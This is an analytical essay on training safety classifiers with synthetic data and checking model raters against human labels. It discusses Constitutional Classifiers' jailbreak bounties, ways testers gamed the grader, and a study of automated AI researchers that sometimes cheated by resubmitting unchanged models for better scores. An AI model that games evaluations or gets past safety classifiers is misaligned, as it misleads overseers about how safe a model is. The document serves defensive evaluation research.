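The first prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which was far too much. Anthropic then expanded the list of harmless categories, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. Under the same kind of weapons rules, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. The team made these changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed, but Sharma and colleagues call permitted categories essential for limiting refusals. The biased rater in the example above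 also needs a clearer exception with examples of it, because more images with the old labels would not help.

For its main automated test, Anthropic trained a version of its classifiers on the chemical-weapons rules and attacked it with 10,000 machine-written prompts. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers increased computing use by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, that is about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so the extra refusals mostly affect people asking them for legitimate reasons.

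Models wrote both the training data and the test attacks, and a model graded the answers. Sharma and colleagues included kinds of attack in the test that were absent from the training data, but a blind spot shared by all these models would still make the 4.4% result too favourable. Human testers are a partial check on this.

### What human testers found

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of the prototype classifier, meaning one that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. This is strong evidence that the prototype resisted universal jailbreaks, but the prototype also refused almost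 half of ordinary traffic.

A public demonstration in February 2025 tested what appears to be the improved version, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. For five days, no one got answers to all eight questions, and then four participants did. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

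In the automated test, no single way of transforming a prompt worked on all ten questions, and Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers protect against universal jailbreaks. People found a universal jailbreak within a week, though on different questions, so a developer who had relied on the automated test alone would have been too confident.

The human tests also depended on a model rater, which compared each answer with the details in an unprotected model's answer. Testers of the prototype learned to exploit it. Some got points for very long answers full of loosely related technical material, and others reworded the question until it was harmless. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading, rather than the classifiers, was the weakest component. In the demonstration, the grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for one question.

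*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that further testing exposed two families of attack that the original design handled badly. The attacks worked partly because the output classifier evaluated the answer without the prompt. More synthetic data in the same format would probably not have solved this. The successor, also text-only and trained on synthetic data, evaluates the answer together with the prompt. A detector that requires little compute uses the protected model's internal activations to screen all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

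The new system's computing overhead was 3.5% of the earlier design's, and it flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare that with the 0.38% in the first paper, but their rebuilt version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%. Most of the drop in refusals therefore seems to come from different thresholds.

Human testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the successor and found one serious vulnerability. Testers of the earlier design found 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The successor is probably more robust, but one vulnerability is too few to say by how much. Experts outside the bounty also found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

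More synthetic data helped up to a point. Sharma and colleagues caught more attacks at the same false positive rate when they trained on larger datasets, but the successor's low-compute detector stopped improving after about a quarter of the data. That detector also did about equally well when trained on the pipeline's labels or on a larger classifier's scores. Both sets of labels came from Anthropic's models applying the same rules, so the comparison provides little evidence on whether human labels would have been better.

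### Replacing human data step by step

Anthropic's results can't show how much the contractors' queries contributed. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, varied the share of human data directly by replacing human-written training examples with synthetic ones in steps. They used eight text datasets for fact-checking and answering questions from evidence, tasks unrelated to safety.

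Replacing up to 90% of the human data with synthetic data lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% caused a severe drop. Adding as few as 125 human examples improved models trained on purely synthetic data. Getting the same improvement from synthetic data alone took about ten times as many additional examples.

These results would make sense if synthetic data had gaps that more data from the same source wouldn't fill. But 125 human examples chosen at random might not fix a rare systematic error. In the training set with 2% medical nudity, only two or three of those examples would contain medical nudity. A developer would probably gain more by using the human labels for exemptions and other cases that models are likely to misread.

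Synthetic data may also work less well for judging safety than for checking facts. *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2023) reports that synthetic training data worked less well for subjective tasks, and for the more subjective examples within a task. The generated examples were less varied than real ones, especially on subjective tasks. UnsafeBench's labellers agreed only moderately, which suggests that safety labels are often subjective too.

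Both studies used models that are now old. Newer generators may produce more varied data, so 90% may not be a fixed limit. Subjectivity is less likely to stop being a problem, because where reasonable people read a rule differently, a classifier trained on one model's labels will learn only one reading.

A developer could isolate the effect of the labels by running a similar experiment on an image classifier. People and a model would label the same images, and the developer would replace the human labels with the model's in steps, train a classifier at each step, and score it against a separate human panel.

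### Filtering with an imperfect verifier

Researchers worry about model collapse, a decline in quality when models train repeatedly on the output of other models. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting the better examples can prevent it. A developer can use a verifier to discard bad synthetic examples instead of adding human data.

The verifier doesn't have to be perfect. If a share p of the examples has correct labels, and the verifier keeps a share c of the correct ones and w of the wrong ones, the share of correct labels after filtering is

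p × c / [p × c + (1 − p) × w]

Filtering machine-labelled data with a verifier raises label accuracy whenever the verifier keeps a larger share of the correct labels than of the wrong ones. For example, a generator labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and the verifier keeps 90% of the correct labels and 20% of the wrong ones. That leaves 720 correct labels and 40 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 80% to about 95%.

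Filtering can still make one category worse. If 20 of the 1,000 images show medical nudity, the generator might correctly label 15 as harmless and wrongly label 5 as violations. A verifier that always flags medical nudity would discard the 15 and keep the 5. Every image of medical nudity left in the training data would then be wrongly labelled a violation, although most were labelled correctly before filtering. *Beyond Model Collapse* describes synthesized data as "a skewed distribution" rather than a noisy version of the truth, and a biased verifier can skew it further.

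When the developer repeats the process, the verifier's bias can also limit how much the model improves. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) examines repeated training with an imperfect and possibly biased verifier, using linear regression, one of the simplest statistical models. It finds that filtering can improve a model in the short term, but the effect depends on the amount of synthetic data and on the verifier's bias and selectivity.

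Suppose, as a toy example, that images are rated for gore from 0 to 100 and the policy forbids anything above 50. A classifier's threshold is 60, and its verifier's is 52. If each round of training moves the classifier's threshold halfway towards the verifier's, it falls from 60 to 56, 54 and 53, and then approaches 52. The error shrinks from 10 points to about 2, but further rounds can't remove the rest. A better classifier that started at 51 would also move towards 52, so the same process would make it worse.

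Real classifiers don't move by such a simple rule, but any verifier that is consistently wrong in one direction poses the same danger. The developer would see the classifier and the verifier agree more after each round, and would need labels from another source to discover that 52 is the wrong place to stop.

### Synthetic attacks as training data for the target model

Developers also train the target model on synthetic attacks paired with safe answers. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) had a model write text attacks from the viewpoint of invented people, such as engineers and pharmacists. They trained a verifier to score each prompt by how many of six small target models it is likely to defeat. Prompts scoring 6 went into a "Hard" set and those scoring 5 into a "Medium" set.

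The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,000 Medium prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o, plus 7,000 ordinary instructions. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, as rated by Llama Guard 2.

| Test prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRed-Hard | 70.4 | 0.4 |
| ReNeLLM, automated attacks | 44.6 | 19.4 |
| CodeChameleon, automated attacks | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| BeaverTails, from the human red-teaming group | 1.6 | 0.1 |

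The near-perfect result comes from testing on prompts made by the same generator as the training data. The success rate of ReNeLLM's attacks fell by more than half, so the training carried over to some unfamiliar attacks. In the other two tests, the attack success rate was already so low before training that the results don't show much.

The prompts' labels may also be wrong. When Diao and colleagues asked eight models whether the Medium prompts could lead to unsafe answers, GPT-4o answered yes for 90%, Claude 3.5 for 74%, and the other six for between 10% and 60%. Diao and colleagues think the danger is too well hidden for most models to detect. But some of the prompts may be legitimate professional questions, in which case the training taught the model to refuse them. The model's score on a test of general conversation fell only slightly, from 7.2 to 7.0, but such a test may contain few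 questions like these.

### Safe answers that weakened safety

Training on safe answers can also make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach three smaller models to refuse harmful requests as OpenAI's o1-mini does. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's answers. They gave o1-mini about 28,000 harmful text prompts in ten languages and trained the students on its replies.

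The team then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages, and used GPT-4o to rate the answers. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the prompts. The table shows the students' rates of unsafe answers.

| Student | Before training | All of the teacher's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
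| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students became less safe in the main run. When the team repeated the training with different random seeds, Llama's small decline in safety was not statistically significant, but the other two declines were. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe. The original students lost general ability too, with scores on school mathematics problems falling by 5 to 8 points.

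Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is "boundary" answers, in which o1-mini, the teacher, avoided direct harm but discussed the dangerous subject at some length. Another model classified about a third of the teacher's answers as boundary answers and 57% as simple refusals. Training only on the simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than the original models, and roughly halved Gemma's unsafe rate compared with training on all the answers. The student may learn from the teacher to discuss dangerous subjects without learning where to stop.

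Other causes could have contributed. Training on simple refusals also removed the tenth of answers that fitted neither group and made the dataset smaller. The team treated all of o1-mini's answers as correct, without filtering out failures. If o1-mini failed as often on the training prompts as on the test, about 870 of its "safe" answers were unsafe. A student model trained only on short refusals might also refuse harmless questions, which this measure would not detect.

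Rating errors by GPT-4o are unlikely to explain the whole result. In a check of 300 answers from the trained students, GPT-4o labelled 150 unsafe and people labelled 136. The paper reports this as a 4.6% discrepancy, but that figure compares only the totals, which can hide offsetting errors. People also checked no answers from before the training, so the check can't rule out that GPT-4o judged the new style more harshly. Even so, Gemma's unsafe rate rose by about 15 points on average across the repeated runs, much more than the five-point gap between GPT-4o and people.

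An accurate label is therefore not enough when the target model has to imitate the labelled text. Borderline images seem to have made ShieldGemma 2's classifier more precise, but a classifier only has to learn which side of the policy boundary an example is on, while a chat model also learns how close to that boundary its own responses should be.

### Automated researchers

Anthropic has had more success by letting models run the training experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to reduce in small text models, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five copies worked in parallel on each failure. Each copy proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

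The score for each benchmark b is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap to 1.0. The researchers tried to maximize the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 33%, but its geometric mean would be 0. This makes it harder to get a high score by exploiting a weakness in one benchmark. When the team let the researchers optimize for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

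The rules also excluded some shortcuts that may have caused problems in the multilingual study. The researchers were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and 74% of their methods used the target model's own outputs. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, a check that Zhang and colleagues' student models would probably have failed.

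On all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, an automated audit that uses simulated conversations, they worked on almost every failure. Two related projects had similar results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes agents that outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, a problem close to learning from imperfect labels.

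Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. But people had up to eight hours to write an idea and no chance to test or revise it, while the automated result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The scoring also puts first attempts at a disadvantage, since the geometric mean falls to zero if one benchmark shows no improvement. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities.

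Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, for the same reason. A more informative result is that the automated researchers performed no better in 30 runs that started from a human idea than in 30 that didn't. This suggests the systems didn't need people to give them a direction for these particular problems, although people had already defined the failures and chosen the benchmarks.

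The team also tried the approach on a much stronger model. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data that brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The winning dataset had only about 2,400 examples. However, Sonnet had optimized for the same Petri audit that measured the result, and the early version had already received some safety-related training.

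The automated researchers sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly for resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases, but it was also the model doing the research, so it may have missed the same problems in both roles.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that even if a model isn't trying to cheat, its research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other models notice, which could leave the developer confident in a model that isn't safe. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that existing benchmarks or audits can measure. If none of those tests cover a kind of violation, an automated researcher gets no signal that the model still commits it.

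## How many human labels it takes to check a model rater

The more examples people have to label to check a model rater, the less human work the rater saves. A few hundred human labels can be plenty or nearly useless, depending on how common violations are, how the developer picks the examples and what the developer wants to know.

### An error table from an audio study

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that makes models that take spoken input refuse harmful requests more often. The paper measures attack success with a model rater, a small Mistral model fine-tuned on human judgements. To check the rater, annotators labelled 500 responses from five audio models, with and without the defence. The annotators didn't know which model had produced a response, whether the defence was on or what label the rater had given.

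| | People: violation | People: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater: violation | 183 | 43 | 226 |
| Rater: harmless | 3 | 271 | 274 |
| Total | 186 | 314 | 500 |

The rater's recall is 183 of 186, or 98.4%, and its false positive rate is 43 of 314, or 13.7%. It flagged 45.2% of the responses, while people found violations in 37.2%, so it overestimated how often the models produced violations. Most of the raters in the earlier human checks underestimated this rate.

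The rater and the annotators agreed on 90.8% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.81. Neither number shows whether the rater tended to flag too many responses or too few. If all 46 disagreements had been in the same direction, the measured violation rate would have been 9.2 points too high or too low. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, in general, a rater that agrees with people a share A of the time can be off by 1 − A in either direction. If the rater had 90.8% agreement on each of two models, their measured rates would have to differ by more than 18 points for agreement alone to guarantee their ranking.

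### Correcting the flag rate

If a developer knows a rater's recall r and false positive rate f, the share of responses it flags, p, follows from the true share of violations, v:

p = v × r + (1 − v) × f

Solving for v gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and was made for imperfect screening tests:

v = (p − f) / (r − f)

With the numbers from the audio study,

v = (0.452 − 0.137) / (0.984 − 0.137) = 0.315 / 0.847 = 0.372

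which is the annotators' 37.2%. The match is no evidence that the correction works, because r and f came from the same 500 responses. The formula becomes useful when the developer applies it to a much larger set that only the rater has labelled.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction together with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in r and f. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

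[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − v)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + v² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

where n is the number of machine-labelled responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers that people labelled harmless and violating. More machine labels shrink only the first term. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected ones did so about 95% of the time. They also tried the method on human preferences between chatbots' text answers. The intervals were valid there too, but they were between 18 and 27 points wide.

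### The same rater where violations are rare

A developer may want to use the same rater on a stream of responses of which only 2% are violations. If the error rates stay the same, the rater flags

0.02 × 0.984 + 0.98 × 0.137 = 0.154

or about 15% of the stream. Out of 10,000 responses, it would catch 197 of the 200 violations and raise about 1,342 false alarms. Only 13% of its flags would be right, compared with 81% in the sample.

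The correction still gives 2% on average, but with a wide margin of error. The false positive rate of 13.7% comes from 314 harmless responses, so its standard error is 1.9 percentage points. Because almost all responses in the stream are harmless, that uncertainty carries directly into the corrected rate. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected rate would be 2% plus or minus 4.4 points, even with unlimited machine labels, so the developer could not tell a stream with no violations from one with 6%.

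Without the rater, people labelling 500 randomly chosen responses from the stream would estimate the violation rate at 2%, plus or minus 1.2 points. Correcting the rater with the audio study's 500 labels is about as informative here as having people label 39 responses from the stream. At the audio study's violation rate, the corrected rater is more precise, with a margin of 2.9 points on a large new set, compared with 4.2 for 500 human labels alone.

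Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected rater does better than human labels alone, given the same number of human labels. If the rater is right 90% of the time on both violations and harmless responses, the corrected rater does better only when the true violation rate is between 17% and 83%. If the rater is right less than about 85% of the time on both, the corrected rater never does better.

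### When the error rates don't carry over

All of this assumes that the rater has the same error rates in the new set as in the checked one. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays unbiased if only the share of violations changes. But a set with fewer violations usually differs in other ways, and its harmless responses may be harmless for different reasons.

All 43 false alarms in the audio study were refusals in which the model also explained why the request was dangerous or suggested a legitimate alternative. The rater flagged them because of their topic. Ordinary traffic contains few such refusals, so the rater would probably flag far less than 15% of it.

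The paper's own results show how unstable the false positive rate is. Lin and colleagues played 520 harmful requests from a standard set to Kimi-Audio without the defence, and the rater flagged none of the responses. At a false positive rate of 13.7%, it should have flagged about 71 even if every response was harmless. The correction turns that 0% into minus 16%. With the defence on, seven of the eight attack success rates in the main results are below 13.7%, so the correction makes them negative too.

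How the team chose the 500 responses may be part of the reason. The rater flagged 45% of the checked sample, but its flag rates on the main audio test average 24% for the same five models with and without the defence. Lin and colleagues write that they stratified the sample by model and condition, which doesn't explain the gap. If flagged responses were overrepresented, both error rates in the table are misleading. Reweighting the sample to a flag rate of 24% would lower the false positive rate to about 6% and recall to about 96%.

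Lin and colleagues argue that their rater's errors make the defence look less effective than it is. They are right if the error rates are the same with and without the defence, because the raw difference between the two conditions is then 0.847 times the true one. But a defence that works by causing refusals changes the kind of response being rated, so the error rates could easily differ. The check is too small to show whether they do. If it were divided evenly over ten combinations of model and condition, each would have about 31 harmless responses, which gives a margin of error of 12 percentage points on each false positive rate.

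*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with one shared set of error rates can rank them in the wrong order. Fiedler had model raters mark text answers to exam questions and measured r − f, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, the shared correction ranked the better model as worse, with high confidence. The correction divides by r − f, so a mismatch in error rates distorts the result more when the rater is weak. Song and colleagues' GPT rater, whose recall differed enormously between target models, would cause the same problem in a safety test.

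Fiedler recommends reporting r − f for every model, with its uncertainty, before trusting a corrected comparison. People then have to label responses from each model, which removes much of the saving. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes an extension that lets the error rates vary between regions of the output space, such as refusals and direct answers, but each region would still need enough human labels.

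### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids the assumption about error rates. People label a random sample of the very responses the developer wants to measure, and the rater labels both that sample and a much larger one. The estimate is

v̂ = M − (m − H)

The estimated violation rate is M − (m − H), where M is the share of the large set that the rater flags, m is the share of the small sample that it flags, and H is the share of the small sample that people call violations. In the sample of 500 audio responses, the rater flagged 45.2% and people called 37.2% violations. If the rater flagged 46% of a large set drawn the same way, the estimate would be 46 − (45.2 − 37.2) = 38%.

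The correction works whichever way the rater is biased, as long as the small sample is random. But the developer can't reuse it on a different population. In the 2% stream, the rater flags 15.4%, and subtracting the same 8 points would give 7.4%, almost four times the true rate.

A poor rater can also make the estimate noisier than the human labels alone. The usual remedy is a weight λ on the machine labels:

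v̂ = H + λ × (M − m)

With λ = 1 this is the estimate above, and with λ = 0 the estimate ignores the rater. The term in brackets shows whether the small sample happened to contain a higher or lower share of flagged responses than the large set, and λ determines how much the developer adjusts for that difference.

With the best weight and unlimited machine labels, each human label is worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

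ordinary ones, where ρ is the correlation between the rater's labels and people's. For yes-or-no labels,

ρ² = (a − b) × (r − f)

where a is the share of violations among flagged responses and b is the share among passed ones. In the audio sample, a is 183/226 = 0.810 and b is 3/274 = 0.011, so

ρ² = 0.799 × 0.847 = 0.677

and a human label is worth 1/0.323, or about 3.1. In the 2% stream, a falls to 0.128 and b to 0.0004. This makes ρ² = 0.108, and a human label is worth only 1.1. The rater's recall and false positive rate are the same in both cases, but when most flags are false, knowing that the rater flagged a response says little about whether it is a violation.

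Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method when the human labels are a random sample. Applying their formulas to the audio rater's error rates, with unlimited machine labels, gives the value of one human label:

| Method | 37.2% violations | 2% violations |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1 | 1 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 2.1 | 0.12 |
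| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 2.7 | 0.17 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 3.1 | 1.1 |

At 2%, the Rogan-Gladen correction would need about eight times as many human labels as ignoring the rater and counting from the human labels alone. The best weight for the rater is 0.80 in the sample but 0.13 in the stream, so the rater contributes little to the best estimate in the stream.

The gains shrink a little in practice. With 500 human labels and 10,000 machine labels, the 3.1 falls to 2.8. The developer also has to estimate the best weight from the human labels, which adds error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) analyses this for normally distributed data and finds that the method beats human labels alone only above a minimum sample size. If the correlation is zero, the method always does worse.

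*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses the correlation to estimate how many human labels a study needs. Measuring a rate near 37% to within 3 points would take about 1,000 human labels alone, or about 320 if combined with the audio rater. Measuring a rate of 2% to within 1 point would take about 750 human labels alone, or 670 with the rater.

### The factor-of-two limit

A better statistical method would not help in the second case. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat the best-weighted prediction-powered estimate when people label a random sample and the method uses only the two sets of yes-or-no labels. They then prove that the rater cannot cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if its agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score.

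In a safety test, the model's score is its share of safe responses, so the condition means that the rater makes at least as many errors as the model commits violations. The rater's errors are missed violations plus false alarms, and the model's violations are missed ones plus caught ones. Missed violations count in both totals, so there must be at least as many false alarms as caught violations, which means at most half of the rater's flags are right.

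The cap follows from the formula for ρ². The first factor, a − b, can't exceed a, the rater's precision, and the second can't exceed 1. So for any rater that does better than chance, ρ² can't exceed its precision. If that precision is at most one half, a human label is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

Dorner and colleagues say the cap applies when the rater is no better than the model it judges. That comparison is natural for exam questions, where the rater has to know the answers itself, but less intuitive in safety testing, where a rater can be much more capable than the model and still meet the condition. If 98% of a model's responses are safe, the rater has to agree with people more than 98% of the time to avoid the cap. In the 2% stream, the audio rater would agree with people on 86.5% of responses, so the cap applies. In the original sample, it agreed on 90.8% while only 62.8% of responses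 were safe, which is why a label there could be worth 3.1. As developers make models safer, their tests get closer to the case where machine labels save the least.

Dorner and colleagues ran their experiments on text, using exam questions and chatbot comparisons. The best possible saving in human labels was below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The earlier studies they review rarely found gains above 50%.

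The limit doesn't hold when judging is much easier than the task being judged, or when the developer has enough data to train a specialized rater that makes very few mistakes. A rater that gives a probability also provides more information than one that gives only a yes or no. Using Llama 3.1 405B's probabilities increased the savings, to slightly more than a factor of two for a model only 5% less accurate than the rater, though a similar cap still applied to stronger models. ShieldGemma 2 produces a probability, so a developer who checks it should keep that as well as the verdict. The proof also assumes that people label a uniformly random sample, but a developer can choose the sample differently.

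### Choosing which responses to label

When violations are rare, a random sample wastes most of the human work on responses that are plainly harmless. The developer can instead split the stream into flagged and passed responses, draw a random sample from each, and weight the results by the size of each group:

v̂ = p × a + (1 − p) × b

For the audio rater, the best split would put about three quarters of the labels on flagged responses. Each label would then give as much information as about 4.3 randomly sampled ones, whether the violation rate is 37.2% or 2%. The rate doesn't matter because oversampling the flagged group makes up for its small size. In theory, this plan needs the fewest human labels of any considered here. Measuring a 2% rate to within 1 point would take about 180 labels instead of 750.

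Those 180 labels would not give the developer good evidence that the rater's recall is as high as the calculation assumed. Only about 45 of them would go to passed responses, where the expected share of violations is one in 2,600, so people would almost certainly find none. If people find no violations in k randomly chosen responses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true share is about 3/k. For 45 responses, that limit is nearly 7%, which would mean far more violations among the passed responses than the rater caught.

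A safer plan would spend about 135 labels on flagged responses and 300 on passed ones. The labels on flagged responses would estimate the violations the rater caught, as a share of the stream, to within about 0.9 percentage points. If the 300 passed responses contained no violations, the violations the rater missed would make up at most about 0.8% of the stream. The total of 435 labels is still well below 750. But lowering the upper limit on the share of violations among passed responses to 0.1% would take about 3,000 labels on passed responses with no violations found, and no weighting formula reduces that number.

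A developer could divide the passed responses further, by the rater's score or by whether a second rater flagged them, and label more of the suspicious ones. The developer must still choose responses at random within each group and know each group's size. The strangest cases that reviewers happened to notice may be excellent training data, but the developer can't calculate a violation rate from them.

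The best plan also depends on what the developer needs to know. To measure precision, the developer only needs to label flagged responses, and 200 labels would estimate the 13% in the example to within 5 points. For the overall rate in a test set full of successful attacks, a random sample with a weighted prediction-powered estimate works well and requires little planning. Comparing two target models requires labelled responses from both. A developer who expects the share of violations to change from week to week, but has evidence that the error rates are stable, can label one large set and reuse the Rogan-Gladen correction. That set should include many harmless responses of the kind found in the stream, because when violations are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate.

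### Why some human labels are always necessary

Without human labels, the developer knows only the model rater's flag rate, which depends on the share of violations in the set, the rater's recall and its false positive rate, all of which are unknown. A flag rate of 45.2% could come from a set with no violations and a false positive rate of 45.2%, or from a set containing only violations and a recall of 45.2%. More machine labels would make the estimate of the flag rate more precise but wouldn't rule out either possibility.

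Assumptions about the rater can narrow the range. If its recall is between 90% and 100% and its false positive rate is between 5% and 20%, a flag rate of 45.2% implies a true rate between 32% and 47%, and a flag rate of 15.4% implies a true rate between 0% and 12%. These assumptions also need evidence, which normally comes from human labels on similar responses.

Every method here treats the human labels as the truth. Lin and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually combine several people's ratings into one "gold" label, although the criteria for many items allow more than one valid interpretation. If annotators apply one reading of an ambiguous rule and the rater applies another, the correction counts every resulting disagreement as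 the rater's error.

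## How automated pipelines decide cases near the edge of a policy

An edge case is an example whose correct label is unclear because of the policy's wording, exceptions or threshold. More careful labelling doesn't always help, because two raters can both understand the policy and still label the example differently. The right remedy depends on why the label is unclear.

| Cause | Image example | What would settle the label |
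|---|---|---|
| An exception may apply | Open-heart surgery, under a gore rule that exempts medicine, art and news | A clear statement of what the exception covers |
| The rule is a matter of degree | A boxer with blood running down his face | A threshold for how much blood is gore |
| The meaning depends on text or context | The rooftop photograph, with or without its caption about falling | The missing text or facts |
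| The policy didn't foresee the situation | A realistic nude of a person who doesn't exist, under a rule that requires the consent of the person shown | A new rule |
| Informed people disagree | A cartoon about a religion, under a rule against demeaning believers | A decision about whose judgement counts |

One image can fit several rows. For a news photograph of a bombing, people may disagree about whether the news exception applies, whether the amount of blood is acceptable, or both.

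Developers also need to distinguish errors from disputes. An annotator who flags the surgery photograph because she forgot the medical exception has made an error, and will probably change her label when someone reminds her. Two annotators who know the rule on religion and have both studied the cartoon may still disagree. Collecting more labels per image can average out random errors, but on a disputed image, more labels only show more precisely how people are split.

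### Rewriting vague rules as checkable conditions

One approach is to make vague rules more precise before applying them. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes CLUE, a system from Meta that labels images without any human-labelled training data. A language model first scores each rule for objectivity out of 10 and keeps revising rules that score below 9. People can then adjust the thresholds. For example, a rule against people in swimwear posing with their legs apart "in a suggestive way" scored 6. The revised rule, which forbids legs spread at an angle of more than 90 degrees, scored 9.

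CLUE checks an image against one rule at a time. To reduce computation, it first uses CLIP to compare the image with each rule and drops the rules that seem irrelevant. In tests, this removed 67% of the rules but kept 96.6% of the rules that the images violated.

A language model also splits each rule into conditions in advance. For one rule on gore, they are

(a person is visible OR an animal is visible) AND the body has bloody injuries AND the injuries seem to cause imminent death

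CLUE treats an image as breaking a rule only if the whole expression of conditions is true. A vision-language model answers Yes or No to each condition, and CLUE calculates a score from the probabilities of those two words, much as ShieldGemma 2 does.

A threshold of 0.5 works badly here, because some answers are more likely than others even before the model gets an image. Many images of fatal injuries score below 0.5 on the condition about imminent death. CLUE corrects for this by asking the same question without the image. If s is the score with the image and s₀ the score without it, then

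the condition fails if s − s₀ < −0.3 × s₀

the condition holds if s − s₀ > 0.8 × (1 − s₀)

With s₀ = 0.20, the condition fails if its score is below 0.14 and holds if it is above 0.84. For scores in between, CLUE can remove the central object from the image and ask again. A large fall in the score means the answer depended on the object and not on its surroundings. This helps prevent mistakes such as inferring a cut throat from blood on the ground. If the case is still unclear, the model reasons through it step by step.

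Wang and colleagues tested CLUE on about 1,400 generated images, half of which broke one of 14 rules while the other half narrowly complied. With InternVL2-76B as the rater, CLUE reached 94.8% accuracy and 95.9% recall. The same model reached 85.5% accuracy and 79.7% recall when it was given the whole policy in one prompt. CLUE raised the accuracy of the much smaller Qwen2-VL-7B from 68.0% to 86.3%.

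The labels in this test came largely from the prompts, which described scenes that would break a rule or narrowly avoid breaking it. The team removed poor-quality images and those that didn't match their prompts. The scores therefore mostly measure whether CLUE recovers what the prompt described.

Rewriting the swimwear rule raised accuracy from 74% to 98%. But the team generated separate test images for each version, so the result shows only that a model can apply the new 90-degree rule more reliably. The new rule may not catch the images the old one was meant to catch. It would prohibit a photo of a synchronized swimmer doing the splits but allow a suggestive pose with the legs 80 degrees apart.

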